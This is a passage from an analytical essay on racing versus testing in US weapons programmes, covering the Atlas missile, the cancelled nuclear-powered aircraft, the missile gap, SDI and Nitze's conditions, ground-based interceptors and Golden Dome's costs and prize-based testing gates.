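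The committee was relying on a forecast, because the Bravo test was still almost three weeks away. The tests that spring confirmed the forecast, and on 14 May General Thomas White gave Atlas the Air Force's highest development priority. The nuclear tests had in effect served as a feasibility check for the missile, although nobody had planned them for that purpose.

### Schriever's schedule

The Air Force gave Atlas to a new office in California under Bernard Schriever. The usual sequence was to finish and test a weapon, build the factory, build the bases and then train the crews. Schriever's office did all of this at once, an approach called concurrency. By October 1954 it had a calendar of "decision dates" for the nose cone, guidance, engines, complete missile, test sites and training, so that each would be ready when the others needed it (scheme reproduced in Air & Space Forces Magazine).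 Concurrency was not new, but the U.S. Space Force describes Schriever's use of it as larger than in any earlier military development programme. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988) points out that the United States had seldom used it in peacetime until the 1960s.

Schriever's risk was limited, however. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Atlas used rocket engines and other systems that earlier programmes had almost finished developing before engineers began work on the smaller, three-engine missile.

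He also prepared for the possibility that Atlas would fail. Some engineers feared that its thin, inflated fuselage might not withstand the stresses of flight, so the Air Force developed a second missile, the two-stage Titan. Critics objected that Titan duplicated Atlas (Air Force/Space Digest (1964)). Gardner replied that parallel development protected the country against failure and gained time through competition. But Nelson's case for parallel work was strongest while the work was still cheap, and the Air Force went on to put both missiles into service. By 1956, Titan had become difficult to cancel. When senior Air Force officers considered dropping it that year, Schriever argued that the two missiles shared so much subsystem testing that losing Titan could delay Atlas.

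He also benefited from a short chain of command. In November 1955 the Pentagon cut the number of authorities that reviewed ballistic missile decisions from 42 to 10.

The programme's funding was still not secure. At the end of 1955 the plan was for 120 missiles on three bases by January 1960, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. The next year Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, demanded a cheaper plan. Schriever's office asked for $1.672 billion for fiscal year 1958, then cut the request to $1.335 billion by giving up 40 Atlas missiles and spreading out the work. In July 1957 the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, tried to cap all strategic missile spending at $1 billion a year. On 4 October the Soviet Union used an ICBM to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The next day Wilson approved a plan for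 four Atlas squadrons by October 1961 and four Titan squadrons a year later.

### The first missiles in service

Atlas first flew on 11 June 1957. It lost engine power, and a safety officer destroyed it within a minute. The second flight also failed, and the first success came that December. In 1959 the Air Force flew 15 missiles of the D series, the first version meant for service. The first three failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, a history of an Air Force missile test unit, reports that five of the year's last eight flights were very successful and the other three met some of their objectives. The missile proved more accurate than its designers had expected, with a typical miss well under one nautical mile.

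Engineers first recovered a nose cone from an Atlas flight in the summer of 1959, and by October three of the missiles were on alert. A year later military crews took over from Convair's engineers. According to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment, Then Stand Down*, the first five launches that the Strategic Air Command directed all failed, and investigators concluded that Atlas was nowhere near ready for the Air Force to operate unsupervised. If each launch had had an even chance of success, the chance of five straight failures would have been 1 in 32. The Air Force started an emergency programme, Golden Ram, to correct the procedures and retrain the crews.

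So in late 1959 the United States had a small number of missiles on alert but could not rely on them to work. Each missile needed about 30,000 gallons of kerosene and liquid oxygen during the countdown, and a stray spark could blow it up. Haste also left the Air Force with three versions to maintain. By December 1959 it planned four squadrons of the D series, three of the E and six of the F, and the later versions had stronger shelters and a different guidance system. The last squadron came off alert in 1965, according to the Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*.

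Historians consider Atlas the most expensive engineering project up to its time, larger than the wartime atomic bomb project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*. Rockets descended from the missile flew until 2004, and 477 of 576 launches succeeded. This good record includes decades of space launches, so it shows little about how reliable the missiles were in 1960.

### A reactor light enough to fly

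A jet engine heats air and expels it backwards. In a nuclear jet, a reactor supplies the heat, and a heavy shield protects the crew from its radiation. More power requires a larger or hotter reactor. A larger reactor needs a larger shield, and the extra weight requires still more power. A hotter reactor avoids the added weight, but only if its materials can withstand the heat. General Electric (GE), the largest contractor, planned one power plant that would heat air to about 1,500°F and another that would heat it to about 1,700°F. The hotter one would have produced about 60 per cent more thrust, but it needed fuel elements that GE was still developing.

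GE used the simpler "direct cycle", in which air flows through the reactor. Air carries heat away poorly, so the reactor and its shield had to be large. Pratt & Whitney used an "indirect cycle", in which liquid metal carries the heat to the engines. That allowed a smaller reactor and a lighter shield. But as of late 1959, nobody had used the indirect design's coolant in a reactor, its structural alloy was still under development, and Pratt & Whitney had never built a reactor.

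Early advice was hopeful but imprecise. A 1948 review at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that there was a strong probability that some version of nuclear flight was possible, given enough money and skilled people. In *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft* (1950), Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the Pentagon that there were moderately good grounds for expecting even supersonic flight. The first feasibility project cost $21 million and ended in 1951 with the conclusion that nuclear propulsion of aircraft was "technically feasible". Marshall and Meckling later called that phrase nearly worthless, and in this case it did not specify the aircraft's size, weight or speed.

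The small experiments that followed went well. In November 1954 Oak Ridge ran a reactor at temperatures suitable for a jet engine, in a project that cost about $4 million. In January 1956 GE ran a jet engine entirely on reactor heat in a ground test. Convair flew a small working reactor in a modified B-36 bomber, powered by conventional engines, to study radiation. These tests showed that a reactor could power a jet engine, but not that a reactor and its shield could be light enough for a useful bomber.

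GAO audited the programme in 1963. Its history gives successive forecasts of the first nuclear-powered flight:

| Date of forecast | Expected first flight |
|---|---|
| April 1952 | 1956 or 1957 |
| September 1955 | Second half of 1960 |
| April 1957 | Late 1963 or 1964 |
| July 1960 | Mid-1965 |

Eight years of work had moved the first flight about eight years further away.

The programme also had eight different objectives in nine years. The most ambitious came in March 1955, when the Air Force asked for a bomber that would cruise on nuclear power, accelerate beyond the speed of sound near its target, and enter service in 1963. As engineers worked out the details, the bomber's predicted weight rose and its predicted supersonic range shrank. The Pentagon cancelled that bomber in December 1956.

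By then, two senior Pentagon officials had proposed proving the reactor and engine first and building an aircraft only if the results justified one. For a few months in 1957 the programme had no plan to fly, but in April the Air Force restored flight as a goal. After Sputnik, members of Congress appealed to President Eisenhower for faster progress, and the Air Force asked to put a nuclear engine in a converted tanker. Eisenhower refused in February 1958. He reasoned that an early flight with no military use would divert effort from the reactor problems that had to be solved before the Air Force could have a useful aircraft.

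Herbert York, the physicist who later wrote about the hydrogen bomb decision, reviewed the programme in July 1959 as the Pentagon's research director. He found that only a very small fraction of the roughly $900 million spent had gone into a high-performance reactor. Most had gone into materials for the earliest possible flight, turbines, buildings, and studies of how radiation affected tyres, oils and electronics. The aircraft was still at least four years from flying, and York thought it would "just barely fly". By the time contractors completed an $8 million hangar and test facility in Idaho, the Atomic Energy Commission had already decided, without telling the Pentagon, that nuclear aircraft could not make test flights from the site. As of October 1962, the building had been used only to store a few items, and the commission was about to convert it for a different reactor experiment.

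### The false report of a Soviet nuclear bomber

On 1 December 1958 the trade magazine Aviation Week (1958) announced "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber". A newspaper report preserved by Papers Past repeats the technical details: two nuclear engines in 36-foot housings, each producing 70,000 pounds of thrust, and two conventional jets to help with take-off. Many foreign observers had supposedly seen the bomber over Moscow. The magazine complained in an editorial that the Soviets had "beaten us needlessly to a significant technical punch". Time's *Armed Forces* column reported that nobody else had confirmed the story and that the Pentagon doubted it.

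The story was false. Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off* shows that the magazine's drawing strongly resembled the Myasishchev M-50, a real Soviet bomber with conventional engines. The M-50 did not fly until October 1959. Its designers drew up nuclear versions but never built one. In 1961 Soviet engineers flew a reactor in a Tu-95 bomber to study shielding, but conventional engines powered the aircraft. Americans had begun similar flights in 1955.

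American officials had better evidence available. Early in 1958 GE engineers had studied a Soviet book's description of a nuclear jet engine. They found the figures realistic but saw no sign that anyone was building the engine. Yet in February 1959 a GE engineer on the nuclear aircraft programme told aviation writers that the magazine's story was substantially accurate. Another member of his department had sent Eisenhower a report of about 40 pages, saying he wrote as a concerned citizen, and a congressman published it (Ingenium). Both men may have been sincere, but their employer depended on the programme. Despite the story, the Pentagon again declined that summer to set a date for a flight.

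Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme on 28 March 1961, after about $1.04 billion had been spent and while more than 7,000 contractor employees were working on it. He called the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft "still very remote" and expected to save at least another $1 billion, the amount needed to reach a first experimental flight. The Atomic Energy Commission continued some of the research on high-temperature reactors and materials.

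The United States seems to have lost nothing by stopping. No country has since flown a crewed aircraft on nuclear power. Missiles could already reach Soviet targets from American soil, and bombers could refuel in the air. Pentagon analysts had concluded by 1959 that a nuclear aircraft would not be substantially better than one burning ordinary fuel.

### The missile gap

The supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs had a firmer basis, because the Soviet Union did fly one first, in August 1957, about 15 months before Atlas flew its full range. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles in service than the United States. An official intelligence estimate in August 1958 put the possible Soviet force at 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy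 campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

The estimate described what Soviet industry could build if Soviet leaders chose to, and analysts had little evidence of what it was building. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and their flights over it ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot one down. That August a satellite returned its first photographs. By September 1961 analysts had seen enough of the likely missile sites to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though only about four launch pads were operational. They expected little growth in the following months.

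The Soviet missile, the R-7, was a huge rocket that needed an elaborate launch pad and many hours of preparation. Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and waited for a better design. Although the Soviet Union flew an ICBM first, the United States was ahead in deploying them, and much of the alarm came from treating flight and deployment as one race.

In the decision rule for the submarine sensor, q was the chance that a rival would exploit a delay. An estimate of a rival's maximum output sets only an upper limit on q, but American politicians used the estimate as a forecast. No feasibility test of Atlas could have corrected this mistake, because finding out about the rival required satellites.

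### The case for having raced

Gardner and Schriever's decision to start early was still defensible. The first Atlas missiles went on alert more than five years after the von Neumann report, and the first satellite photographs came ten months later. If the United States had waited for good intelligence, it would have started in 1960 or 1961. The Soviet Union chose not to build R-7s in quantity, but nobody in Washington could have counted on that. If the Soviets had built them, the United States could have spent several years facing missiles that might destroy its bombers on the ground, without any missiles of its own.

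The earlier gap in American work also did some harm. *Processes of Weapon Systems Innovation* (Lofgren, 2018) recounts that Edward Teller later ranked the failure to develop an ICBM after the war among the country's worst mistakes. Teller was probably too harsh, since the warheads of 1947 were too heavy for a practical missile. But Convair's few test launches had been cheap and useful, and more of them would have left less to do in 1954. This supports early testing more than early production.

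Even an unreliable missile may deter an enemy who cannot be sure that it will fail. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bomber force, thought the early ICBMs had mainly "political and psychological value". The hurry also had a benefit that nobody could have planned for. Schriever's office developed Thor, a shorter-range missile, alongside Atlas, and although Thor failed in its first flights, it launched the satellites that disproved the missile gap. Glass lists two other concurrent programmes of the period, the Minuteman missile and the Polaris submarine, among those that defenders of concurrency cite as successes.

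Caution can also delay new weapons. In 1962 Schriever told Congress that the Air Force had not started a new weapon system for more than a year, because officials now insisted on defining each one more fully before it began. But he also thought the extra work produced steadier designs and more realistic cost estimates.

Supporters of the nuclear aircraft defended it by arguing that the country had never really raced to build it. The congressional committee on atomic energy complained in 1959 that the programme still had no firm objectives or flight date and that seven advisory committees had reviewed it in a decade. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers believed that GE's engine could already fly an experimental aircraft. Supporters also argued that early aircraft of every kind had performed poorly and that engineers had improved them by flying them. Aviation Week (1963) blamed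 the failure on constant reviews and changes of direction, and GAO agreed that no project of that size could succeed efficiently without stable goals.

A steadier programme might well have flown a nuclear-powered aircraft by the early 1960s, but it would have been much less likely to produce a useful bomber. York expected little or no improvement from the available engine, and the engine that might have improved depended on reactor materials that were still unproven.

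### Why one programme succeeded

Political support does not explain very well why the two programs ended differently. Congress backed Atlas, but some of its members were also the nuclear aircraft's most persistent advocates. Atlas recovered from budget cuts in 1956 and 1957. Schriever's short chain of command surely helped, but stable management was easier when engineers could predict roughly what the missile would do. The Air Force told GAO in 1962 that the nuclear aircraft's goals had shifted because the Air Force's needs and estimates of the achievable technology kept changing. GAO had not examined whether the changes were justified, but if the Air Force's account was right, the confusion came partly from the technical problem.

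The clearer difference is what engineers knew when the large spending began. By May 1954, they knew that a warhead light enough for Atlas was possible, and their engines were nearly finished. Guidance, re-entry and reliability were still serious problems, but engineers could work on them using test flights and second contractors. The central question for the aircraft, whether a reactor hot enough to be useful could be light enough to fly with its shield, was still open in 1961.

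Kennedy stopped the programme a year or two before experiments, planned by the contractors for 1962 and 1963, that might have shown whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was possible. Waiting for the results seems the better choice if feasibility was the only question, but success would have led to another billion dollars of spending before the first flight. The military chiefs could no longer state a requirement for the aircraft, because Atlas had helped to remove the need for it.

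In 1956, Pentagon officials proposed a checkpoint between developing the engine and building the aircraft. This would not have prevented most of the waste, because airframe design and research took only about $102 million of the $839 million in operating costs, while propulsion took $677 million. Preventing it would have required an earlier checkpoint, between developing the reactor's materials and building engines around them.

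## Missile defence from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

Once Atlas and its Soviet counterparts were in service, each superpower could destroy the other's cities and neither could prevent it. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), spent about $30 billion over ten years and deployed nothing. In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered a far smaller defence into service before realistic tests had shown that it worked. In 2025 President Donald Trump revived much of Reagan's aim with Golden Dome. Golden Dome includes a contest in which companies must pass four tests before the Pentagon decides whether to buy space-based weapons.

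A long-range missile burns its engines for three to five minutes, a period called the boost phase. In the midcourse phase that follows, its warheads coast through space along with any decoys. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* explains that striking during boost is attractive because the missile is easy to track and is still a single target. But it is difficult to get an interceptor close enough in time, and for launch sites deep inside a large country, the interceptor has to be kept in orbit.

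### Nitze's two conditions

Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, set out two conditions for any such defence in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. It had to be able to survive an attack, because a fragile defence would tempt an enemy to strike it first. It also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that each addition to the defence had to cost less than the missiles or countermeasures that would cancel it out. Otherwise the enemy would build more missiles. Reagan adopted both conditions as policy, and that year Congress passed a law that barred deployment unless the president certified that the system met them.

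A made-up example shows how hard the second condition is to meet. Suppose an attacker can add a missile with ten warheads for $100 million. The defender's interceptors cost $4 million each, and it fires two at every target. Stopping the ten warheads in midcourse takes 20 more interceptors, which cost $80 million, so the defence meets the condition. Then the attacker spends $10 million on ten decoys that the defender's sensors cannot tell from warheads. The defender now needs another 20 interceptors, which cost eight times as much as the decoys.

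Boost-phase defence avoids the decoys because two interceptors, costing $8 million together, can destroy the missile before it releases them. But the interceptors circle the Earth in low orbit, and at any moment most of them are too far from the launch site to reach the missile. If one in 20 is within reach, the defender must keep 40 in orbit to have two available. Those 40 cost $160 million, so the defence again costs more than the missile, which costs $100 million.

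Nobody in 1985 knew the real figures, but Nitze had given SDI a standard that included a price, which Marshall and Meckling found most claims of feasibility lacked. His standard also accounted for the enemy's response, which a test against a passive target leaves out.

### The physicists' study of 1987

Much of the early excitement about SDI concerned directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, that would cross thousands of kilometres almost instantly. The American Physical Society convened a group to study them, led by Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. The government gave the group access to secret research, and the society published the group's report in April 1987.

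The group found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power, beam quality or both before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Chemical lasers, among the most advanced, had exceeded 200 kilowatts but needed at least 100 times more power. Excimer lasers, which would fire from the ground and bounce their beams off mirrors in orbit, needed at least 10,000 times more energy. The group estimated that even an informed decision about whether the weapons could work and survive would take a decade or more of intensive research.

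SDI officials called the group's assessment too pessimistic, but no laser or particle-beam weapon has entered service against long-range missiles since, so the group's caution looks justified. Like Ulam's hand calculations on the hydrogen bomb, the study cost almost nothing compared with the programme it examined. However, it covered only directed energy, and by the time it appeared the Pentagon's leaders had turned to a simpler weapon.

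### The push to deploy early

In the winter of 1986 to 1987, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged Reagan to commit to deploying a first phase of the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1990s. Small rockets, some based on the ground and others carried in clusters by satellites, would destroy missiles by hitting them. This phase would have stopped only part of a large Soviet attack, but its supporters argued that even a partial defence would make an attack hard to plan.

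The reason for haste was largely domestic. Edwin Meese, the Attorney General, said in January 1987 that he wanted a defence in place so that later administrations could not tamper with it. Officials also pointed to a Soviet lead in lasers, and Pentagon publications emphasised a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. When American scientists and members of Congress visited the site in 1989, they found lasers far too weak to be weapons.

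A Defense Science Board panel led by the engineer Robert Everett reviewed the first phase in 1987 and concluded that gaps in the design prevented anyone from confidently assessing its performance, cost or schedule. Later cost estimates supported the panel. In 1988 the SDI office estimated that the first phase would cost about $115 billion, and within months it had redesigned the system and cut the estimate to about $69 billion.

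In September 1987, Weinberger let six parts of the system move to a more advanced stage of development, but production was still years away. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as usually interpreted, also forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to test space-based defences. The administration proposed a looser interpretation, but Congress refused to fund tests that relied on it.

Nitze's survivability condition also affected the design. A satellite carrying a cluster of interceptors was an obvious target, so in 1990 the Pentagon replaced the clusters with Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors that would each orbit separately. The following year President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping an attack of up to 200 warheads, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed the SDI programme. No president had certified that any system met Nitze's conditions. The country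 spent heavily on SDI and learned that the weapons were not ready, but the conditions helped to keep it from buying them.

### What the Soviet Union did

Soviet leaders took SDI seriously at first. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) and arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) both draw on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, who handled missile questions for the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers are now in an American archive. In 1985 Soviet weapons designers won approval for a huge package of research on missile defence and space weapons. Hoffman counts 137 projects in design and testing alone, at a total cost of tens of billions of roubles. The design bureaus had already wanted to pursue many of these ideas, and SDI gave them a reason to ask for money.

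The best-known product was an 80-ton mock-up of an orbiting laser station. It flew in May 1987, but fired its engines while pointing the wrong way and fell into the Pacific.

Soviet experts also recommended cheaper responses, including decoys, better-protected missiles and more missiles, as Nitze's second condition would lead one to expect. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan confined SDI to the laboratory. In February 1987 he stopped requiring this for a separate treaty on medium-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed in December.

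Podvig concludes that SDI did little to end the Cold War, obstructed arms agreements and strengthened the Soviet arms industry's case for new weapons. American supporters of SDI have long argued that fear of American technology made Gorbachev negotiate. His preoccupation with SDI in 1985 and 1986 partly supports this. But the medium-range treaty came only after he stopped insisting on limits to SDI, and the archives don't show the crippling surge in Soviet spending that the strongest versions of the argument require.

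### Ground-based interceptors, ordered for 2004

By the late 1990s the United States was worried about a handful of missiles from North Korea. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that a country like North Korea could build a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to, and that the United States might have little warning. The next month North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan.

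The Pentagon was then developing an interceptor that would launch from a silo and release a *kill vehicle*, a small craft that steers itself into a warhead in midcourse. Two of its first three intercept tests failed. On 1 September 2000, President Clinton announced that he was not confident enough in the technology to start deploying it and left the decision to his successor. This fully counts as a pause to test feasibility, because development and testing continued.

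George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and on 17 December 2002 he ordered the first interceptors into service by 2004. Six days earlier, a test had failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. By then, interceptors had hit their targets in five of eight attempts. The tests had used a stand-in for the final rocket, and the targets had carried beacons that helped the system track them. The General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that engineers had shown only two of the system's ten critical technologies to be mature.

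The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency placed the first interceptor in a silo in Alaska in July 2004. In the next two intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left the ground. An interceptor of the deployed type first hit a target in September 2006.

The agency then took the same risk again by installing interceptors with a newer kill vehicle that had not yet hit a target. The new model failed both of its intercept tests in 2010. Engineers traced the second failure to vibration that disrupted the guidance system. The agency stopped deliveries, redesigned the part and achieved a hit in June 2014. GAO found that the cost of proving the new model and repairing the interceptors already installed had grown from $236 million to more than $1.2 billion.

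A simpler replacement, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, was supposed to end these troubles. As North Korea's missiles improved, the agency sped the project up by overlapping development with production, which GAO warned against. The Pentagon cancelled it in August 2019, after spending about $1.2 billion, because it judged the design's problems too hard to fix. Its successor, the Next Generation Interceptor, is still in development. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August that a motor casing had passed a strength test and that the critical design review would follow later in the year. According to the Atlantic Council, the existing force is 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and even a moderate attack would overwhelm it.

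### Was some defence better than none?

Rumsfeld, by then Secretary of Defense, argued that a modest defence was better than nothing and that the military would learn by operating it. The agency could also use the silos to run more realistic tests. And an enemy with three or four missiles could not be sure that the defence would fail.

Supporters could add that a commander would fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each has an even chance of hitting, four shots give a 94 per cent chance that at least one will. This assumes that failures are unrelated, but the vibration problem of 2010 affected a whole model. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a hidden fault that disables every interceptor, and each hits 71 per cent of the time without the fault, a single shot still has about an even chance, but four shots succeed only about 70 per cent of the time. Firing more interceptors cannot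 raise the chance above 70 per cent, but a test could reveal the fault so that engineers could fix it.

North Korea first flew a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017. If the United States had kept developing the system but waited to buy interceptors until the production model had hit a target, it could have started buying them in late 2006 and still been ready years before that flight. In hindsight, the haste of 2002 gained little. But Bush did not know this, and the Rumsfeld commission's five-year warning made a threat by 2004 conceivable. Fear of North Korea excuses the first few interceptors more than it excuses the second model, which the agency installed untested when it already had a working one.

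### Golden Dome's two prices

Trump's executive order of 27 January 2025 called for a defence of the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including those of Russia and China. On 20 May he said that it would cost $175 billion and be complete in three years, as SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) recounts. General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, has since raised the cost by $10 billion to speed up some space systems. In his April testimony to the Senate, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (2026), he put the total at about $185 billion through delivery in 2035, some seven years later than Trump's original date.

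In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that developing, deploying and operating such a system for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, had requested the study, warning that the risks of "repeating history" were real.

CBO and the Pentagon were pricing different systems. The Pentagon had not disclosed how many weapons it planned to buy, so CBO designed a system to meet the executive order. PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes its description of the result as "one illustrative approach". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists the design's four layers of interceptors:

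| Layer | What CBO assumed |
|---|---|
| Space | 7,800 satellites, each carrying an interceptor |
| Upper surface layer | 3 sites with 60 long-range interceptors each |
| Lower surface layer | 4 sites with 48 smaller interceptors each |
| Regional | 35 sites with shorter-range interceptors and radars |

The Pentagon's figure covers about ten years instead of 20. CBO thought that other military budgets might be paying for some of the interceptors, and suspected that the Pentagon was planning a smaller system than the order described. The space layer accounts for most of the gap. CBO priced it at $743 billion, so removing it would leave about $448 billion over 20 years.

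The layer needs so many satellites because of the orbital problem in Nitze's second condition. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's explanation that engaging ten missiles launched at nearly the same time, with two shots at each, requires 20 interceptors within a few minutes' reach of the launch sites. Keeping 20 within reach takes 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one within reach. At their altitude, the thin upper atmosphere drags satellites down within about five years, so maintaining the constellation for 20 years would take about 30,000 of them at an average of $22 million each. Cheaper rockets would reduce the total only slightly, because CBO had already assumed a low launch price and launches still made up less than 5 per cent of the layer's cost.

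Guetlein replied that CBO was "not estimating what we're building" and had scaled up old technology to cover a continent, according to Breaking Defense's *CBO's $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data* (2026). CBO agreed that it was not estimating the system his office is building. David Mosher, CBO's director of national security work, said in August that the Golden Dome office had refused every request for a briefing, but that a briefing would probably not change an estimate of what the order required. Members of both parties also complained about unanswered questions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). The office briefed CBO five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September, according to Novelly's *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (2026).

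Other estimates vary even more. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, has calculated that the programme could cost from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the number of interceptors in space. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Republican who supports the programme, told a conference that the president's full vision would be "a multitrillion-dollar project", according to TribLive. The Pentagon's $185 billion may be a realistic estimate for a limited system, but it cannot cover the defence that Trump announced.

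### Nitze's conditions applied to Golden Dome

No law now requires Golden Dome to meet Nitze's conditions, as one did for SDI, but Guetlein accepts the reasoning behind the second, on cost. He told the Senate that using a small supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper weapons was "an economically untenable proposition in the long term". He expects new technology to reverse that cost ratio.

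Space-based interceptors would cost far more than the missiles they are meant to stop. CBO's first 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion, or $17 billion for each of the ten missiles they could stop. If the constellation grows in proportion to the attack, covering an eleventh missile would cost another $17 billion, before any replacements. Even if that missile cost the attacker $500 million, a generous figure, the defender would pay 34 times as much. To break even, each satellite would have to cost about $640,000 instead of $22 million. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the defence, because satellites that can stop ten missiles from one region can also stop ten from another. It does apply to a large salvo from one area, which Russia or China could launch. CBO judged that its system could fully engage an attack by a regional power such as North Korea, but that a full-scale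 Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

The survivability condition is no easier to meet. The Atlantic Council points out that the interceptors would pass over hostile territory on predictable paths about every 90 minutes, where missiles, lasers and jammers could reach them. CBO's estimate leaves out the cost of protecting the interceptors.

Supporters of moving quickly point to what rivals are building. Guetlein testified that China was on track to double its missile forces, and he listed new Russian weapons designed to get past American defences. These are reasons to want a defence, but they are also examples of the response that Nitze feared, and CBO expects that a new American missile defence could prompt more of them. In February 2026 General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said that adversaries had "already put interceptors in space". A spokesperson later gave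 TWZ examples of what he meant, none of which can shoot down a long-range missile. They included anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or the air, and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm.

### Four gates and a prize

Guetlein argues that engineers have demonstrated each capability a space-based interceptor needs, such as guiding an object in space and manoeuvring one in the atmosphere. But he told the May conference that nobody had combined them in one weapon or shown it to be affordable at scale. "I believe the physics are there," he said. The engineers of the nuclear-powered aircraft could have said the same in 1956, after a reactor had run a jet engine on the ground, but Guetlein has organised a test of what remains unproven.

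The Space Force has signed 20 contracts with 12 companies, together worth up to $3.2 billion. Space Systems Command's *Space Force selects technical direction agent for SBI program* describes the method as one in which companies invest early and compete for more money at set milestones. They pay for their own prototypes and collect prizes as they pass. Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) gives Guetlein's account of the four gates:

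1. Complete a design and test its components.
2. Build something that can go into space.
3. Prove that it works there.
4. Prove that it works as part of Golden Dome.

He said the Pentagon would only then ask whether the weapon was affordable and could be built in quantity, and decide whether to produce it. His office had placed no production orders.

On 11 August 2026 he announced that all 12 companies had passed the first gate, but said he had not yet seen the results. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the tests involved propulsion and sending data from sensors to interceptors, and that the companies did not all have to demonstrate the same things. Because every company passed, the first gate does little to show which designs are best, but that is acceptable for a first check of components. The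 second gate should reveal more because it requires flight tests, due to begin in 2027, in which a company must put an interceptor at a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first to do so will get another $40 million.

The last gate originally carried no prize. Under the plan described in *DoD envisions prize competition for boost-phase SBI prototypes*, companies had to destroy a government-launched target by June 2029 to earn the right to negotiate a production contract. Some in the industry called the scheme "insane" because of how much of their own money they would have to spend. *Space Force Seeks Space Interceptor Prototypes* (Liang, 2025) also reported doubts about whether the prizes were large enough.

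CSIS's *Can Prize Competitions Deliver Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptors?* makes the fullest case against using prizes to develop the interceptors. Prizes have worked best for clear goals that attract many entrants, often people who care more about prestige than profit. The largest Pentagon prize fund in the most recent federal data was $1.85 million, and most of the Pentagon's contests asked only for a concept. Winning ideas can also be useless to the sponsor. Netflix paid $1 million for a better way of recommending films but never used it because the gain did not justify the cost. Google's $20 million prize for a private Moon landing expired in 2018 without a winner.

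CSIS, a Washington research institute, preferred the method NASA used from 2006 to develop cargo flights to the International Space Station. NASA contributed about $800 million, sharing the cost of each step with the companies, and then bought flights at fixed prices. Twelve companies have entered, despite the worry that profit-seeking firms would stay away. The Netflix problem remains, because an interceptor could pass all four gates and still cost too much to buy by the thousand.

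### Testing and racing together

The gates let the Pentagon test and race at the same time in one important respect, because they put several designs through trials in parallel while prototypes are still cheap, as Nelson recommended. The prizes total less than 2 per cent of the $172 billion that CBO's first constellation would cost. Under the decision rule for the submarine sensor, testing first would be the better choice even if the interceptors had a 90 per cent chance of proving worthwhile, unless the expected loss from delay exceeded about $15 billion. The companies' own spending should also count as a cost of testing, but if the interceptors were less likely to prove worthwhile, that spending would have to be several times the prizes to make testing first the worse choice.

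The bonus for finishing first speeds up the trials without committing anyone to production, which is the kind of haste Klein favoured. The ground-based interceptors, by contrast, went into their silos before passing the equivalent of the fourth gate.

The schedule threatens this arrangement. Guetlein announced in September that Golden Dome would come in two stages. The first, due by 2028, will connect existing weapons and sensors to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as directed energy. Connecting proven equipment by 2028 is a reasonable form of concurrency. But the Space Force also intends to demonstrate an initial capability for space-based interceptors in 2028, although its contest schedules no actual interception until June 2029. The Atlantic Council calls 2028 an artificial deadline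 tied to the election cycle, and thinks a working new national defence by then is almost certainly unachievable. If officials declare the interceptors ready in 2028, they will do so without results from the most informative test, which was meant to guide that decision.

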